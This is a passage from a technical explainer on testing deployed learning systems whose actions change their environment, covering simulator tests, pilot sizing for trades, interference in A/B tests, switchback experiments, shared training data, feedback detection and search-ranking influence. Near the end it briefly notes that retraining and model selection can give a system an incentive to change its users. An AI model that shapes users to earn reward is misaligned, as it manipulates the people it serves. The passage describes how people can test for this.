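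| Robust training with elliptic sets | Historical data and a range of plausible responses | None | Minimum value if the real response is in the set | A set that is too small or too large |
| Opponent-aware learning | Opponent's goals and learning rule | Repeated play, real or simulated | None in general | Opponent learns differently than assumed |
| Population training | Varied opponents that react | None if play is simulated | None against new kinds of opponent | Population lacks the opponents met in use |

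## Tests that can reveal the problem before full deployment

Testing has the same problem as training. Suppose the logs from the two-road town show 500 drivers on each road every morning, with trips of 20 minutes on A and 25 on B. If both roads slow down as traffic grows, sending everyone to A could make the average trip 2.5 minutes longer. If both roads have enough spare capacity that their times never change, the same policy would make the average trip 2.5 minutes shorter. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show the developer which case is true.

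Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that data collected under one model generally can't show how another model would perform once deployed. A developer therefore has to either change what the policy does and observe the response, or make an assumption about the response. For example, the developer of a navigation app could use a drop in logged traffic during school holidays to estimate how each road slows as it fills, assuming that drivers sent by the app affect a road in the same way as drivers who choose it themselves. That assumption is reasonable for congestion but less so for market prices, because other traders react to what they think an order means.

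### Tests in a simulator

Interventions are cheapest to run in simulation. A developer with a reactive simulator can start by running the same policy with 1%, 5%, 20% and 100% of the users or the trading volume. If the result per user or per share gets worse as the percentage rises, the policy depends on having little effect on its environment. If the result doesn't change at all, the simulator may not be reacting to the agent.

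In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a test of this kind with 20 GPT agents that chose daily between two identical roads. A road used by n agents took 20 + 4n minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Some agents saw the previous day's travel times. The rest received a tip naming the less crowded road and a warning that many drivers might switch to it. The typical trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. A pilot that warned only five agents would have shown trips getting six minutes shorter, but warning all 20 made them 24 minutes longer.

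Warning a few agents helped because the two groups made opposite mistakes. About 70% of the agents who saw travel times chose the previously less crowded road, compared with about 4% of those who received the warning. If 30% receive the warning, the share choosing that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. If more agents receive it, they crowd onto the other road.

The result also depends on who the drivers in the simulator are. Twelve groups of people, 240 in all, stayed close to an even split whether they saw the travel times or the tip and warning. A developer who used GPT agents in place of human drivers would have predicted a traffic jam that people didn't cause. A test should also report results for agents and people separately, because a combined average can hide differences between them. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and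 the people's averaged 44.

Paired runs like those in the LOB-Impact benchmark can also test a policy. The agent is visible to the simulated environment in one run and hidden in the other, so the difference in reward is the effect of the simulated reaction. A policy that makes money only when hidden depends on nobody responding to it. If the two runs are identical, the simulator doesn't react to the agent, and a good score in it is no evidence of how the policy will do in deployment. But a difference doesn't prove that the reaction is realistic. The benchmark's neural simulators reacted far too strongly, which the researchers could tell only because others had measured impact in real markets.

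Detecting problems with retraining requires a longer simulation that covers several rounds. For each round, the developer should record how much the model changes, what result it predicts and what result it gets. The routing app's swings between roads would appear as large changes that never shrink. The bus company's profit keeps falling even though every new version of its model predicts an improvement. The size of the changes alone would not reveal this, because they shrink each round, which looks healthy. The simulation should also include any step that selects among candidate models, since the tests by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can reveal an incentive that training alone leaves hidden.

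Even if retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. A crude check is to test a few policies that are very different from the stable one, each in the environment it produces. For the bus company, one trial at full service would be enough.

A policy that will face rivals needs a separate test because rivals look for weaknesses that ordinary simulated users never probe. The developer freezes the policy and trains an opponent against it. An opponent rewarded for lowering the policy's score gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, while one rewarded for its own profit behaves more like a real competitor, such as the rival in the two-firm market. If the policy's score keeps falling as the opponent trains, that is a warning sign. The test can also be too harsh, because an opponent that plays millions of simulated games may find weaknesses that no real rival could run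 enough trials to find.

### How large a pilot has to be

A live pilot measures the environment's real response to the agent, but only at the pilot's size. In the earlier invented trade, with σY at 100 basis points, buying a fraction q of daily volume costs 66.7√q basis points on average. A pilot that buys 0.04% of a day's volume costs about 1.3 basis points, while the full trade of 4% costs about 13.

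A developer who assumes the cost per share stays constant will predict 1.3 basis points for the full trade, a tenth of the true cost. A developer who assumes it grows in proportion to trade size will multiply by 100 and predict 133 basis points, ten times the true cost, and would probably abandon a trade that could have earned $2,667.

Running pilots at several sizes can reveal the right rule for how cost grows with size. Under a square-root rule, cost doubles whenever size quadruples, as with costs of 0.7, 1.3 and 2.7 basis points at 0.01%, 0.04% and 0.16% of volume. Such small costs are hard to measure. If σ is 1%, Y is 1 and the trader spreads each purchase evenly over a day, random price moves shift the average price paid by about 58 basis points (100/√3). To get a standard error of half the true cost, the developer then needs about 7,500 purchases at 0.04% of volume but only 75 at 4%.

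Both pilots buy the same total amount, three days' worth of the market's volume, but the small one costs a tenth as much in market impact. The small pilot would take decades in a single stock. Trading hundreds of stocks at once could reduce this to weeks, if the developer can subtract the price moves the stocks have in common.

### Why ordinary A/B tests fail

A scaling rule based on the cost of trading would not help with the routing app, because the app shortens trips when few drivers use it and lengthens them when everyone does. Suppose the developer gives the app to 100 of the 1,000 drivers, chosen at random. Road A then takes 20.5 minutes and Road B takes 24.5. App users average 20.5 minutes and everyone else averages 22.5, so the app seems to save two minutes. But if all 1,000 drivers used it, trips would take 2.5 minutes longer than before the app existed.

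This comparison is an *A/B test*, in which a developer randomly assigns people to a new version (the treatment) or the old one (the control) and compares their results. The difference predicts the effect of a full launch only if each person's result doesn't depend on which version other people get. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*.

In a shared market, interference can come from customers moving between the treatment and control groups. Suppose every listing on a rental site normally gets ten bookings, and the site raises its fees for half the listings. Each of these loses three bookings, because two guests leave the site and one books a control listing instead. The treated listings now have seven bookings each and the controls eleven, a difference of four. But if the site raised the fee for every listing, the third guest would have no cheaper listing to move to, and each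 listing would lose only two bookings.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured this bias on Airbnb in a test of higher fees for hosts. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher fee listing by listing, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee. The ordinary method of assigning fees listing by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Assigning fees by cluster reduced the estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.277.

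*Cluster randomisation* reduces the bias but makes estimates less precise, because there are fewer independent units to compare. The true bias was probably larger than estimated, since guests also compare listings in different clusters. Hosts seem unlikely to have caused the bias by copying one another, because only 13% of them searched for specific dates in their own area over a month.

Another option is to keep the ordinary test and correct the result with a model of the interference. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes how Lyft did this when it tested a scheme for positioning its drivers. Uncorrected estimates can be wrong by as much as an order of magnitude, according to the paper. In Lyft's validation experiments, the remaining bias appeared small compared with the bias the model had removed.

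### Switching a whole market back and forth

When a market doesn't divide into separate clusters, a *switchback* experiment can give everyone the new policy for one block of time and the old policy for another, usually in random order. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a fare algorithm by treating a large city as a single unit. Drivers and passengers under the new fares then never compete with others under the old ones.

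The blocks can still affect each other. As *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out, drivers may begin a block in places they went to because of the previous pricing rule. This *carryover* makes the difference between the policies harder to measure. Under the model in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than 1/T^(1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding the data from a burn-in period after each switch helps considerably. With the paper's corrected estimator, the experiment needs to be only a little more than four times as long.

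The timing of the switches also matters. If a company alternates the policies every hour, the morning rush from 8 to 9 gets the same policy every day, and the company may mistake the rush for an effect of that policy. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) uses this example to argue against regular switching.

Switchbacks also need a lot of data. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, derives a formula for experiments that assign each combination of area and time block at random. Compared with an A/B test on the same number of observations, the variance of the estimated effect is larger by a factor of

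1 + nS(1 + c²).

In this formula, n is the average number of observations in each combination, and c is the standard deviation of the combinations' sizes divided by their mean. S is the share of the variation that comes from shocks common to a whole area or time block, such as bad weather. With n at 20, S at 0.2 and c at 1.5, the factor is 14, so the switchback needs 14 times as much data for the same precision. That data has to come from more areas or more blocks, because observations in the same block share the same shocks and collecting more of them hardly helps.

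Switchbacks are unsuitable when people respond slowly. Airbnb's guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking, so one guest could see several policies before making a decision. Longer blocks reduce this problem but leave fewer blocks to compare. In advertising markets, an experiment that runs long enough to collect the data it needs may outlast the conditions it assumes are constant, according to *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020).

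### Separate training data

Two versions of a recommender can interfere with each other even if their users never compete, because companies often retrain both on the same pool of data. Suppose a new version explores by showing recently published videos. The old version then learns from the new version's data which of those videos people like, and its recommendations improve. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this *symbiosis bias*.

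In a simple case of their model, g₁ is the benefit a recommender gets from training entirely on the new version's data, and g₀ is the benefit from training entirely on the old version's data. A full launch would gain g₁ − g₀ from better data. An ordinary test misses all of this gain because both versions train on the same half-and-half mixture. If each version trains only on its own half of the data, the comparison captures (g₁ − g₀)/2. Cluster randomisation captures more than that if less than half of what the system learns about each user comes from users in other clusters.

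Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items over 100 periods. In the worst cases, the ordinary test exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. Separate data reduced the bias but left each algorithm with less to learn from. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem when the treatment group is small. One remedy Brennan and colleagues describe is to compare two equal-sized groups and leave everyone else on the old version, outside the comparison.

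Their field evidence comes from a large recommender system that promoted recent content in a quarter of countries. Among the control countries, those whose users had more content in common with treated countries also watched more of the recent content. Shared training data would produce this pattern, but the result is a correlation and doesn't measure the bias precisely.

Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tested the effect in live advertising auctions. They first gave a reference model all the traffic for two days, so that it learned only from its own data. For the next two days they split traffic between this model and an older one to create a mixed log. They then trained new versions on the log in different ways and ran them alongside the reference model for three days.

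| Training data | Cost per click | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's own data | 19.58 | 13.33–32.16 |
| Shared log | 9.73 | 5.95–20.08 |
| Separate data | 10.74 | 7.08–16.59 |
| Shared log, filtered by bid | 20.02 | 12.16–34.61 |

The filter removed the older model's records wherever the new model would have bid less, since the new model might have lost those auctions. Here, a lower cost per click means that the test misjudged how the model would perform on its own, not that the model improved. Separating the data hardly helped, but this comparison is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the reference model had learned from different days and from more of its own data than the separate-data version. Oh and colleagues limited the test to one advertiser on one exchange to avoid losing much revenue, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

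### Telling self-caused drift from outside drift

After a pilot begins, the incoming data may change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard for distinguishing these changes from those the policy causes. Suppose a lender wants to know whether approving loans attracts more applicants like those it approves. CheckerBoard divides applicants into bands by a feature such as income. Instead of using the lender's usual model, it predicts repayment for everyone in alternate bands and default for everyone else, then swaps the predictions after a fixed number of applicants. If approvals attract similar applicants, the number in each band will change in step with the swaps, whereas changes caused by a recession would not.

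The method measures how the density of cases changes during each period, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and applies a statistical test to the difference. In simulations where predictions discouraged similar cases, it detected the feedback in 4% of runs at the weakest setting, 50% at ten times that strength, and at least 94% at a hundred times or more. Longer periods between swaps made weak feedback easier to detect.

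Across the experiments, CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs with no feedback. The researchers consider this low, but their test used a 1% significance level, which should raise one in about 1% of runs. Sudden outside changes rarely caused errors unless they came more often than the swaps. A gradual change could cause errors if a group of applicants drifted from one band to another before a swap.

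Standard drift detectors can't identify the cause of a change, and some miss self-caused drift entirely. DDM, which looks for rising error rates, never detected the feedback in these simulations because the feedback made the model's predictions more accurate. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the data, detected all but the weakest feedback, but it would also respond to drift the model didn't cause.

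The researchers had no real data with known feedback, so they added artificial feedback to real datasets. CheckerBoard worked well on loans and drinking water but failed on credit-card fraud, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. It also has to start before the model and its users reach a stable point, because the data then stop changing. Its greatest practical obstacle is that it makes wrong predictions on purpose, which a hospital couldn't accept. If a prediction triggers help at a cutoff, as in the Wisconsin schools, comparing people just above and just below the cutoff can reveal the effect without misclassifying anyone on purpose. This comparison only shows the effect for people near the cutoff.

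### Measuring how far a search engine steers clicks

Outsiders can sometimes measure a deployed system's influence without the company's cooperation. The formula for the company's performative power is

P = max over a of the average over people of E|z(a₀) − z(a)|,

where a₀ is the company's current action, a is any alternative and z is the outcome of interest, such as whether a person clicks on a link. Any single change that researchers test gives a lower bound on P. *Performative Power* (2022) derived such a bound from an earlier study of search advertisements, in which the top position received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, a difference of 21%.

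Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension to measure how much the order of search results changes what people click. Whenever one of their 85 participants searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly either rearranged the results before they appeared or left them unchanged. Over five months, the researchers collected about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a 44% reduction. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with shopping boxes, a one-place drop and the presence of boxes and advertisements together reduced its clicks by 66%.

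Whichever result appeared first usually got the most clicks, so the researchers describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable. If a search engine used only clicks to evaluate its ranking, the clicks would support several different orders. Google's original order seemed to reflect relevance, because its top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there.

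The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted. The experiment measured only immediate clicks, so it couldn't show how websites or users would adapt if Google changed its ranking permanently. Larger changes might also have driven participants away. The European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because the search results had become noticeably worse.

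### Effects that appear only at full scale or after a long delay

Some failures don't appear in a small pilot, however precise its measurements are. Congestion may begin only when most drivers follow the same app, and a rival may not respond until it loses enough business to notice. A developer can sometimes reproduce full-scale conditions by giving the policy to everyone in one isolated town instead of 1% of people everywhere. A single stock or a worldwide video platform has no such isolated part, so the full response may first appear at launch.

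Other failures take longer to appear than most pilots last, because tastes change over months and people move house over years. Keeping some towns on the old policy for that long would provide a comparison, if people and data don't move between towns. Simulation is faster, but the developer has to assume how people change.

| Failure | Cheapest test that could expose it | When it may first appear in real use |
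|---|---|---|
| Trades too large for the market | Vary trade size in a simulator with realistic impact | As trades grow |
| Simulator that doesn't react | Paired runs with the agent visible and hidden | Any size |
| Retraining that cycles or settles on a poor model | Simulate several rounds of retraining | After several deployments |
| Reward for changing users | Incentive tests on the whole training process, including selection | After a long delay |
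| Weakness that rivals can exploit | Train an opponent against the frozen policy | When rivals notice and adapt |
| Crowding among users of the same system | Vary the share of users in a simulator | Possibly only near full scale |
| Two versions sharing customers | Cluster randomisation, or switchbacks if responses are fast | During an A/B test |
| Two versions sharing training data | Simulate the test with shared and separate data | After the first retraining |
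| Slow changes in tastes or habits | Simulate many periods with users who change | After months or years |
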